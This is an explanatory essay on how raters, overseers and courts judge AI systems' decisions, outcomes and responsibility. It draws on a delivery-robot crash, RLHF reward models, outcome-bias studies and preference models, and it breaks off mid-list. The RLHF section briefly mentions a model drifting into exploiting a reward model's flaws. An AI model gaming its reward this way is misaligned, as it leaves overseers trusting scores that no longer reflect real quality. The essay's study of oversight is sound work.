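# How well human feedback and oversight judge AI systems' outcomes and responsibility for them

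## The three things a judge of an AI system can assess

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems at several stages. While a company trains a chatbot, paid workers compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one, and the company adjusts the chatbot to favour answers like those. Once a system is in use, staff watch it and step in when it goes wrong. After an accident, police, insurers, courts and regulators try to establish what happened and who has to pay. These practices are usually called human feedback and human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that many fields now regard oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

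How well human feedback and oversight work depends on how people judge the AI system, and "judging an AI system" can mean different things. Suppose a delivery robot carrying groceries can take two routes to a customer's door. The pavement route takes twenty minutes and is about as safe as walking. The short cut saves six minutes but crosses a main road against the lights, and one in a hundred such crossings ends in a collision. The robot takes the short cut, no car happens to come, and the groceries arrive early.

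The *outcome* is what happened after the system acted, including any luck, and here it was good. *Decision quality* is how good an action was given what the system could have known when it acted. The robot's decision was bad because saving six minutes does not justify a one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash. *Responsibility*, which people rarely consider when groceries come early, is how much credit or blame for the outcome belongs to the robot, the customer, the company that built the machine or the company that runs it.

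Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) reports that a Bolt delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light in front of a city bus on the evening of 26 October 2026. The driver braked hard, but the bus hit the robot. The outcome was plainly bad, since up to nine passengers were injured, according to the bus company.

The decision is harder to grade. In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, the robot's developer, Starship Technologies, says that darkness and a lit billboard behind the signals may have confused the robot, that its light sensor did not work properly, and that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced its choice to cross. If the robot's software registered a green light, crossing was a reasonable response to a false input, and the decision worth judging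 may be the earlier one people made to deploy the robot with that sensor after dark.

Responsibility was handled separately from the robot's decision. According to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, the bus's insurer compensates injured passengers whoever caused the accident, and only then works out the cause and may recover the money from the robot's owner. The passengers can therefore be paid before anyone has judged the robot's decision.

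### Four combinations of decision and result

Cross good and bad decisions with good and bad results, and there are four cases. The statistician Mark Otto gives each a nickname in Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), a column on decision analysis. Applied to the robot, they look like this:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | It waits for green and arrives safely ("deserved win") | It waits for green, and a driver who ignores the lights hits it ("bad beat") |
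| **Bad decision** | It crosses on red, meets no traffic and arrives early ("dumb luck") | It crosses on red and a bus hits it ("just deserts") |

A judge who sees only results can sort these four cases into just two groups. The judge puts the careful robot that was hit by a reckless driver with the robot that ran the light and crashed, and puts the robot that ran the light and got lucky with the careful robot that crossed safely. If a reckless crossing has a one in a hundred risk of collision, the judge approves 99 of every 100 such crossings. A robot that crosses recklessly on every trip still has an even chance of having no collisions after 69 trips. Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage of the four, because the flawed process is rewarded before anyone notices the flaw.

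Real cases do not always fit neatly into the table. Otto recalls a scheme that used a statistical model to help set duck-hunting rules. In a dry year with few ducks, the model still prescribed a liberal season, and the technical team went along with it. They later learned that none of the regulatory teams had used the full season it allowed. Otto leaves open whether the technical team had decided well or got lucky, and the question seems hard to settle because the regulatory teams' restraint had changed the result.

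Stanford Engineering quotes Ron Howard, a founding figure of decision analysis, for the strict view that the quality of an outcome gives no basis for rating the decision before it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, apply this view to a judge who has all the information the decision-maker had, and relax it for other judges. They separate what only the actor knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. In the robot's case, at first only the robot has the camera image at the kerb, only the judge knows about the crash, and both have the street map. When the actor has much of the relevant information and the judge doesn't, a bad result is fair evidence that something was wrong with the decision, as in Baron and Hershey's example of a space-shuttle accident. A judge can also learn the odds from the results of many similar decisions, much as someone can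 learn the share of red cards in an unfamiliar deck by drawing from it. But a judge who already knows the odds and still rates the same decision better or worse because of how it happened to turn out is making a mistake that psychologists call outcome bias.

In Rhein-Zeitung's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026), Starship's operations chief, Pepe Aaviksoo, defends its robots by saying that they had crossed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times. If every crossing carried the same independent risk, 4,000 successful crossings would put that risk below roughly 1 in 1,300, with 95% confidence. But the company's own account of the crash suggests that the risk varied, so it matters how often a robot had met that junction in the dark with the billboard lit. The count of successful crossings would also include any earlier crossing on red when no bus happened to be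 coming.

### Who judges, and what they see

A *rater* is a person who scores or compares AI outputs to produce training or evaluation data. Raters see a prompt and, typically, two answers to it, and they usually have only minutes to judge them. Nobody has yet acted on either answer, so there is usually no outcome to assess.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) finds that developers rarely make explicit what a rater should be right about, and distinguishes three roles a rater may have. Raters may extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, as when a form asks which answer best fits company policy. They may give evidence, for instance on whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Or they may hold a kind of delegated authority, as a representative sample of the public whose choice settles how the system should behave.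 The role determines what counts as an error. A rater who stands in for the designers errs by departing from their view, even if the designers have the facts wrong. When raters have delegated authority, there may be no correct answer.

An *overseer* monitors a running system and can step in before the outcome is settled. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient before it does harm. The time available depends on the task. A radiologist may be able to look at a scan again, while a person minding a vehicle may have a second or two. ERR News reports that Starship's robots generally travel on their own, but an office team takes over when necessary. Some overseers work more slowly. Developers may watch aggregate data over days or weeks for signs that a model's performance is drifting, and a hospital's compliance officer may order retraining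 based on patients' reports. Gaube and colleagues warn in particular against making an overseer responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

Courts, regulators, investigators and auditors are *oversight bodies*. They usually start work after the event and know how it ended, but they may have months to assess it, and they can often demand video, logs and testimony. In *Accountability* (2014), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes two kinds of accountability, and both occur with AI. In forensic accountability, a tribunal applies a standard that existed beforehand, as when a court hears a claim over a crash. In agent accountability, a principal, such as someone who has hired an estate agent, chooses her own grounds for assessing the work and may dismiss the agent on them. A shop can drop its robot supplier in this way without proving fault.

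Waldron adds that an agent owes the principal an account she can understand, and may not tell her to find out for herself. If that duty applies to AI systems at all, it presumably falls on the firms that hold the logs.

### How ratings become behaviour

Raters' judgements shape the system itself, while overseers and courts act on it from outside. The main method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what raters prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates it with a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. The procedure works roughly as follows.

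1. The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people.
2. The developer collects two answers to one prompt. In the PRISM case a user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking recent sources because political positions can change.
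3. A rater picks the better answer, here GPT-4's. If several people rated the same pair, the developer combines their votes, for example by majority.
4. The developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts raters' judgements. It gives each answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other.
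5. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, partly because it could otherwise drift into exploiting the reward model's flaws.

In the usual version of step 4, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either of two answers with the same score. If one answer scores one point higher, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is about 73%, and with a three-point lead it is about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to match these probabilities to raters' actual choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. A high score therefore does not show that an answer is good in absolute terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment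 of deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measuring device.

One variant, direct preference optimisation, trains on the paired choices without a separate reward model. Others replace the human rater with another AI system or an automatic check, such as one that tests whether a sum is right.

### Correcting a system and choosing one

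Liu and colleagues point out that paired comparisons are used both to train models and to produce arena-style rankings, in which people vote between the answers of competing models. These rankings help people decide which model to trust.

Political scientists have long debated a similar pair of aims for voters. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) contrasts sanctioning poor performance with selecting good types of politician. Voters sanction when they remove a bad incumbent to give the next one a reason to try harder, and select when they use the incumbent's record to judge who would govern well. Starship's planned software changes are an example of correction, while a city council deciding whether to let the robots stay would be selecting.

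The comparison is loose in one respect, because elections influence politicians through the prospect of losing office, whereas training changes a model directly, whether or not the model anticipates anything. So correction is more powerful with AI, and mistaken correction does more harm. If training rewards the robot for a crossing that was safe only by luck, the robot will cross on red more often. Correction therefore requires judging the decision itself, or seeing enough results for the luck to average out. For selection, a long record of results may be enough, so long as future conditions resemble past ones.

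A judge's poor understanding of what an AI system did does not seem enough, by itself, to determine which aim suits the judge. Writing about elections, Fearon, as quoted in *Accountability and representation in repeated elections with uncertain policy constraints* (Meirowitz, 2003), says that selection is the better description when voters can barely observe or interpret politicians' conduct and the candidates differ in ways that voters can partly detect. Meirowitz disagrees. In his model, voters never learn what constraints the government faced, yet they do better by keeping both parties partly in check than by always electing the party that looks best in advance.

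Pursuing one aim can also hinder the other. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that stronger incentives can make results less informative about a politician's quality. This happens when effort substitutes for ability, because hard work then narrows the gap in results between more and less able politicians.

*A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu, 2019) estimates a related effect using data on US governors. Among governors who would otherwise make little effort, the chance of a second term leads an estimated 27% to work hard in their first. About two-thirds of the gain to voters comes from this discipline. But it also makes those governors resemble the conscientious ones, which cuts the benefit of choosing whom to re-elect by about 30%. These estimates come from a model of elections, so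 the figures do not carry over to AI, but the mechanism plausibly does. Once developers have trained every system towards what raters like, the same raters' approval is weaker evidence of which system deserves trust.

### Why judges fall back on shortcuts

Suppose a rater has to choose between two long answers about a tax problem. The outcome is months away and depends on what the user does next. To grade the decision, the rater would need to know what a competent adviser could have known and what else was worth recommending, which may take more expertise than the rater has. Responsibility is just as hard to judge, because there is no harm yet to trace to anyone.

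So the rater answers an easier question, such as which answer is longer or sounds more confident. A *shortcut*, or heuristic, is an easily seen feature that a judge uses in place of the quality asked about. Using one can be reasonable, since careful answers are often longer than careless ones. Judging a decision by its result is also a shortcut. Baron and Hershey call it a generally useful heuristic that people also apply in cases where it is inappropriate. They think it is most useful when the judge has little other information, especially if decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

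A rater's choice between two answers does not record the reason for it, which is a problem for training. GPT-4's answer about the South African president was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious than the other answer. The rater may have chosen it because they knew that Ramaphosa held the office, or simply because they liked the fuller reply. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the learned score represents whatever aspects of a response the rater was using, so if the rater was judging by length, the reward model learns to give longer responses higher scores.

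## How knowing the result changes the judgement of a decision

Judging a decision by its result makes sense when a judge knows little else about it. Baron and Hershey tested whether people still do it when they don't need to. They gave undergraduates everything the decision-maker had known, including the odds, and then told them the result.

In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions of this kind, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice would be inexcusable) down to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Baron and Hershey reminded them to grade the thinking behind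 the decision.

Students rated the decision to operate 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, lower in 9%, and the same in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the effect would probably have been larger if each student had seen only one version.

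Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven had rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four students said they had ignored the results, but their ratings differed by 0.29 to 1.43 points depending on the result.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description mentioned. Baron and Hershey therefore turned to gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing could have no extra information about the outcome. Forty students rated choices on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, their rating depended on how the gamble would have turned out. They rated that choice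 at 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won.

Another experiment bears more directly on whether to trust a system with the next decision. Members of a university class on decision-making imagined a fellow student drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card was red. The student could choose between a deck that was half red and one whose make-up nobody knew, and drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red one. Switching was sensible after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of reds, but a slight mistake after a red one. The student who lost both draws had therefore decided better than the student who won both. But of the people who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. After reading about two losses, three became more willing and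 12 less willing.

The reason people do this is less clear. A death during surgery may draw attention to the risk of operating. Baron and Hershey found some signs of this in ratings of physicians' decisions, but not when patients decided for themselves. Some students seemed to treat luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good result shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

### A larger replication

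In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered their main hypotheses and exclusion rules before collecting data. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. Ratings of the decision averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

The gap was wider when the physician had decided (1.10 standard deviations of individual ratings) than when the patient had (0.77). In the original experiment, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.21. Aiyer and colleagues warn against reading much into the increase, because the designs differ and they used only one medical condition. They also had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so their data can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Ratings varied much more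 after a failure, which suggests that people agree less about a decision once it has gone wrong.

Most of the new participants, unlike those in 1988, thought the result *should* count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale. This makes it harder to call the effect a bias. Some participants may have understood "evaluate the decision" as "say how it went", a possibility that had already worried Baron and Hershey. The clearest evidence of bias comes from the 44 people who said that the result should not count. The group is small, but they still rated the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

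Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants how responsible the decision-maker was. The ratings were 6.01 out of 7 after a success and 5.51 after a failure. The researchers had expected higher ratings after a failure and call the result somewhat surprising, since earlier research found that people hold a driver more responsible for an accident when the harm is severe. The question's wording may partly explain this. Participants rated responsibility "for the decision made to go ahead with the operation", and a person can be fully responsible for a decision without being to blame for a death. The result is therefore a poor guide to blame when an AI system causes harm.

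Participants who read that the operation succeeded were also somewhat more likely to think that most people would have chosen it. In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome bias.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Knowing the result can also change what people think the odds were, an effect called *hindsight bias*. In a 1975 study that Baron and Hershey describe, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a scenario and told some of them how it ended. He asked those people what probability someone who didn't know the ending would have given it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) lists legal proceedings and the analysis of nuclear accidents among the settings where researchers have documented this bias.

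Suppose a delivery robot crosses a main road against the lights, at a one-in-a-hundred risk of a crash, and crashes. A judge with hindsight bias thinks the risk must have been obvious and much higher than one in a hundred. A judge with outcome bias accepts the figure but still thinks worse of the crossing than if the robot had crossed safely. The same judge can make both mistakes, and Baron and Hershey expect the two together to distort an evaluation more than either would alone.

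Hindsight bias and outcome bias need different remedies. If the robot's log holds an estimate of the risk from before the crossing, an investigator can use it to correct a distorted memory of the odds. The log won't correct outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey's students showed even though they had the odds in front of them the whole time.

### When a result is fair evidence

Most judges of AI systems know less than those students did, so it would be a mistake for them to ignore results. How much should they learn from a single result?

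Suppose a company has bought a system that is either careful, failing 5% of the time, or careless, failing 10% of the time, and that before any use the two are equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities after a single result:

- After one failure, the probability that the system is careless is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or 67%.
- After one success, the probability that it is careful is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%.

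A failure is twice as likely from the careless system, so seeing one makes the judge much more confident that the company has that system. Both systems nearly always succeed, so a success is weak evidence of which one the company has. After one failure, the judge would need to see 13 successes in a row to return to even odds.

Even so, one failure leaves a one-in-three chance that the system is the careful one. Now suppose the company wants to compare two systems' failure rates from results alone. It needs about 430 trials of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 5% and 10%, if it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equally good systems. Rare failures require many more trials. With failure rates of one in 2,000 and one in 1,000, the same test takes about 47,000 trials of each system.

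At the other extreme, the judge has examined the system and already knows it is the careful one. Careful systems fail 5% of the time, and this was one of those times. The failure may matter a great deal to whoever it harmed, but it should not change the judge's view of the system. Similarly, if the judge has all the information the system had when it acted, the result should not change the judge's view of that decision.

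Outcome bias is hard to detect outside the laboratory because people judging a decision usually have only some of the relevant information. A manager who reacts to a bad result may be reasoning well from what little they know. Researchers therefore look for results that carry no information about the person being judged. *Overrewarding Luck and Lucky Streak* (Yashiki, 2025) sets out a condition from the economics of contracts, under which a result deserves no weight if, given everything else the evaluator can see, the person's behaviour made no difference to the chance of success.

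### Executives and the price of oil

The price of crude oil comes close to meeting that condition for the head of an American oil company. It fell sharply at the end of 1985, for example, because Saudi Arabia changed its policy. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, write a firm's performance as *a* + *δo* + *u*, where *a* is what the chief executive does, *o* is luck that shareholders can observe, such as the oil price, *δ* is how strongly that luck affects the firm, and *u* is luck that shareholders can't observe. In the standard theory, shareholders should subtract *δo* from performance and base pay on the rest. Tying pay to the oil price gives the executive no reason to work harder, and it makes pay more volatile, so a cautious executive will want extra money to accept it.

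Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether boards reward executives for luck, using data on the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. They predicted each firm's performance from the oil price alone, then measured how closely executives' pay followed the prediction. If boards filtered out luck, pay would not follow the prediction. A 1% rise in shareholder wealth raised pay by about 0.38% in general, and by 0.35% when the oil price caused the rise. Exchange rates and industry-wide swings gave similar results in a sample of 792 large corporations. Davis and Hausman, in *As Luck Would Have It*, found the same pattern in later data on 80 oil and gas producers, where a 10% rise in oil prices raised executives' pay by 2%.

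The details suggest that outcome bias only partly explains pay for luck. Davis and Hausman found that executive pay rises more when oil prices go up than it falls when they go down. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23% to 33%. They conclude that some executives have gained control over their own pay, and that a good year gives them cover to take more. A board in that position may know that the good results came from the oil price.

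Well-governed companies pay their executives less for luck than other companies do. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that executives earn more when oil is expensive because their skills are then worth more to rival firms. If that were the reason, well-governed companies should pay for luck just as much as the others.

### Coaches and managers

Sports coaches are a better test because misreading a result hurts their own team. Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price studied professional basketball in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015). A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price reports that such teams have nearly identical winning records over the five games before and after. Yet in data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up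 after a close loss than after a close win. A summary from BYU, the researchers' university, gives a wider gap, reporting that coaches made changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses.

Coaches also reacted to the other team's luck. A coach has almost no influence over how many free throws the opponents make, but when they made 80% of them instead of 70%, the coach was slightly more likely, by about half a percentage point, to change the line-up for the next game. Reacting to narrow losses seems to do more harm, and the researchers estimate from their model that hasty changes lead to about one extra defeat a season.

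Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same jump between narrow losses and narrow wins in men's professional basketball. They also found evidence of outcome bias in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, and report that the bias has weakened over time.

Yashiki studied managers judging other people's performance, which is closer to what a person rating an AI system does. He analysed 15,703 balls that major-league baseball players hit to within 20 feet of the outfield wall between 2015 and 2019. Some cleared the wall for a home run, and fielders caught the others for an out. The two groups of batters had almost identical records, but those who hit the home run were about five percentage points more likely to start the next game. The advantage faded slowly and lasted at least ten games. It was larger and lasted longer for white players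 than for players from racial minorities.

The test is imperfect because a ball landing 20 feet beyond the wall travelled up to 40 feet further than one caught 20 feet in front of it, and some of that difference may reflect skill in the swing that season averages miss. But a manager should learn very little from one swing by a player with hundreds of earlier attempts on record. Managers with more experience showed less of the bias, perhaps because they knew their players better or had learned to distrust their own reactions.

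### Voters and the sharks of 1916

In July 1916 a series of shark attacks emptied the resorts of the New Jersey shore, and in November President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued from 2002 onwards that voters there punished Wilson for the attacks. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, estimated that the attacks reduced his vote by about three percentage points in the four affected counties. The claim became a famous example of voters blaming leaders for events that government could not control.

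Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results of presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic effect of the attacks on the vote. They also applied Achen and Bartels' method to coastal states in elections without any shark attacks. According to their later reply, quoted in the statistician Andrew Gelman's *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019), the method showed an effect as large as the one in New Jersey 32% of the time. It gave a statistically significant result 27% of the time, compared with about 5% for a sound test.

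Achen and Bartels answer that they never expected an ordinary shark attack to matter. In 1916 resorts had 75% of their rooms empty in high season, and people explicitly blamed the president. They also defend their choice of counties. They leave out Essex County, for example, because its Democratic boss had worked against Wilson in 1912, the election they use as a baseline. In response to the tests in other states, they say that coastal and inland counties differ politically for many familiar reasons, so finding such differences elsewhere does not prove that the shark attacks had no effect in New Jersey.

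That last reply seems to weaken the case for a shark effect, because if coastal counties often swing differently for reasons unrelated to sharks, the New Jersey shore may have done so in 1916 too. Gelman makes a similar point and concludes that the data fit an effect of sharks and no effect about equally well. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), which returns to the 1916 election, still describes recent studies of "irrelevant events" as reaching contrasting conclusions.

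Achen and Bartels have other evidence, including an analysis of droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century in which voters punished the party in power most of the time. But even a solid effect would not settle whether voters were making a mistake. Fowler points out, in a comment that Gelman prints, that a crisis can teach voters whether the government will help them. Voters might fairly judge a president's response to shark attacks without blaming the president for the attacks themselves. Similarly, when an AI system fails because of a freak storm, people learn little about the system's design but may learn a lot about how its developer deals with emergencies.

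### Trust after a single success or failure

Yang and colleagues followed trust in an automated aid from one result to the next. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, 40 times over, tried to pick out which of two images they had seen before. After a first answer, the participant received a recommendation from the aid, gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct, and marked their trust in the aid on a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Trust changed as follows:

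| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust in the aid fell roughly three times as much after bad advice as it rose after good advice. Researchers have seen this pattern for decades and have called it a negativity bias. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which trust grew slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed. But reacting more strongly to failures is not a mistake in itself. Someone unsure whether an aid is 90% or 70% reliable should treat one error as cancelling out more than four successes. The comparison with trust ratings is rough, because a trust scale doesn't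 measure odds.

The better evidence of outcome bias comes from cases where the participant started with the right answer and the aid gave bad advice. Trust fell by 5.0 points when the participant followed the advice and got the answer wrong, but by only 3.7 when the participant ignored it and got the answer right. The aid made the same kind of error both times, but people partly forgave it when it did no harm. Yang and colleagues call this disconcerting, because an aid influences the outcome of a task but doesn't fully determine it. If supervisors react the same way, those who catch most of a system's mistakes may keep trusting it more than its record deserves.

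However, participants chose whether to follow the advice, so the two situations may have differed in other ways. People who kept their own answer were perhaps surer of their memory and less surprised to learn that the aid was wrong. When the advice was good, the final result made no significant difference to trust.

Over 40 trials, these small adjustments had a sensible result: participants trusted the more accurate aids more. Trust ended at an average of 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. But participants learned the correct answer within seconds of every choice, and people who ask an AI system for tax or medical advice rarely get such quick feedback.

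## Whether raters reward good results or good decisions

Outcome bias makes supervisors misjudge a system, and when raters have it, it can also change the system, because the system learns from their choices. A rater comparing two short clips of a delivery robot might pick the one in which the robot ran a red light and arrived early. The rater may like the early arrival or may think that running the light was a sensible risk. To learn from that choice, the developer has to assume a *preference model*, a formula for how likely a person with given goals is to choose one clip over another.

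### Three preference models

The main preference models share the curve that turns a one-point lead between chatbot answers into a 73% chance of winning:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[S(A) − S(B)])

A and B are the clips, e is the constant 2.718…, and S is the score that the rater supposedly gives a clip. The models differ only in how they define S.

A clip shows a series of situations s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, such as the robot's positions on a map. In each situation sₜ except the last, the system takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ, which is how much the rater values what happened at that step. V*(s) is the total reward that a perfect decision-maker could expect from situation s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the total it could expect if it took action a in situation s and decided perfectly after that.

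- *Partial return* is the reward collected during the clip: S = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁.
- *Change in expected return* also counts how far the system's prospects improved: S = (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁) + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀).
- *Regret* is how much expected reward the actions gave up compared with the best ones available. At each step it is V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ), and the steps add up. Less regret is better, so S = −regret.

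Partial return and change in expected return measure results, including luck. Regret measures decision quality.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* because partial return has some odd implications. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip because only the scraped car has lost any reward so far. Even so, *SP3O* (2026), which presents a new training method, describes partial return as the assumption behind most existing work.

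### A lucky trip through a tunnel

Suppose a delivery van can take a safe road that earns 40 or enter a tunnel. The tunnel earns 45 with probability 3/4 and loses 50 otherwise, for an average of 0.75 × 45 − 0.25 × 50 = 21.25. Entering the tunnel therefore gives up 40 − 21.25 = 18.75 in expected value, whatever happens inside.

This time the van gets through the tunnel and earns 45. A rater compares its trip with one along the safe road. Multiplying all the rewards by 0.1 sets how closely raters' choices follow the scores. The tunnel trip then leads by 0.5 points under partial return, which gives the rater a 62% chance of preferring it. Under regret, it trails by 1.875 points and the chance is 13%. The table shows how this predicted chance depends on what the rater sees.

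| What the rater sees | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole trips; the van gets through | 62% | 62% | 13% |
| Both whole trips; the van loses 50 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 13% |
| Clips that stop after the van gets through but before either trip pays | 50% | 62% | 13% |

Luck need not average out over many ratings when raters choose between pairs, because the tunnel loses one comparison whether the loss on the trip is 50 or 500. If raters judge by results and see a representative mix of trips, they prefer the tunnel in about 47% of comparisons. A reward model that scores only the choice of route will then rate the tunnel almost as highly as the road, though the tunnel is worth about half as much. If the van's chance of getting through rises to 85%, the tunnel is still worth 9.25 less than the road on average, but raters prefer it 53% of the time, so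 training favours the worse route.

### What people chose in a game without luck

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret against people's actual choices. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them a game in which a van moves around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. A coin adds $1 and a roadblock subtracts $1. Participants drove the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or weren't attentive enough, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

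They gave each model the true rewards and measured its prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the clip the person chose. Giving each clip a 50% chance produces a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62, which means it typically gave the chosen clip a probability of about 54%. The regret model had a loss of 0.57, which corresponds to a probability of about 57%. Regret predicted better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

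People clearly considered what could happen after the clip ended. Among pairs with the same small difference in partial return, they tended to prefer the van whose prospects had improved more.

The experiment cannot show, however, whether people were judging decisions or results, because the game contains no luck and so raters never saw a bad decision turn out well. The van always goes where its driver steers it, so the value of an action is the reward it brings plus the value of the next square: Q*(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁). When this is substituted into the formula for regret, the values of the squares in between cancel, leaving V*(s₀) − (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁) − V*(sₙ). This is the change in expected return with its sign reversed, so the two models make identical predictions for every pair of clips.

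### Goals that results cannot reveal

Knox and colleagues also have a theoretical argument against partial return. In one example, a safe option gives a reward of 0, while a gamble has equal chances of winning and losing, with a reward of -10 for losing. The gamble is worth taking if the reward for winning is 11, but not if it is 9.

A perfectly consistent rater who judges by results prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, whether a win pays 11 or 9. The developer therefore could not tell whether the system should gamble, even from an infinite number of these choices. With a rater who judges by regret, the developer could tell immediately. If a win pays 11, this rater prefers the gamble even when it loses, and if a win pays 9, the rater prefers the safe option even when the gamble wins.

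The proof applies only to raters who are always consistent. If raters choose the better result more reliably when the gap is larger, as the curve assumes, how often they choose it indicates the size of the gap. Partial return therefore depends on raters making some inconsistent choices, and making fewer of them as the gap grows.

Partial return has a further problem even when raters are inconsistent. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step raises the totals for two clips of equal length by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change, but the best behaviour may. For example, a van should head straight for its destination if the reward for each step is -1, but drive around forever if it is +1. Preferences between clips of equal length can distinguish these goals under regret but not under partial return. Knox and colleagues collected some pairs of clips solely to help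 the partial return model, and without them it learned to drive worse than a van that moved at random.

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best decision, which Knox and colleagues concede is less likely where raters lack expertise. In the tunnel example, raters would also have to know the odds.

### Changing how people judge

Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and on what the screen asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a paper they revised in 2026, tested this with the same van game. They tried to move people towards a chosen model in several ways:

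- They displayed each clip's partial return or its regret, which they called "opportunity cost". This requires knowing the true rewards, so it served as a proof of concept.
- They taught people to work out one of the two quantities, with practice and corrections. Some people then rated clips from the same game, and others rated clips from a new game about a spaceship.
- They changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

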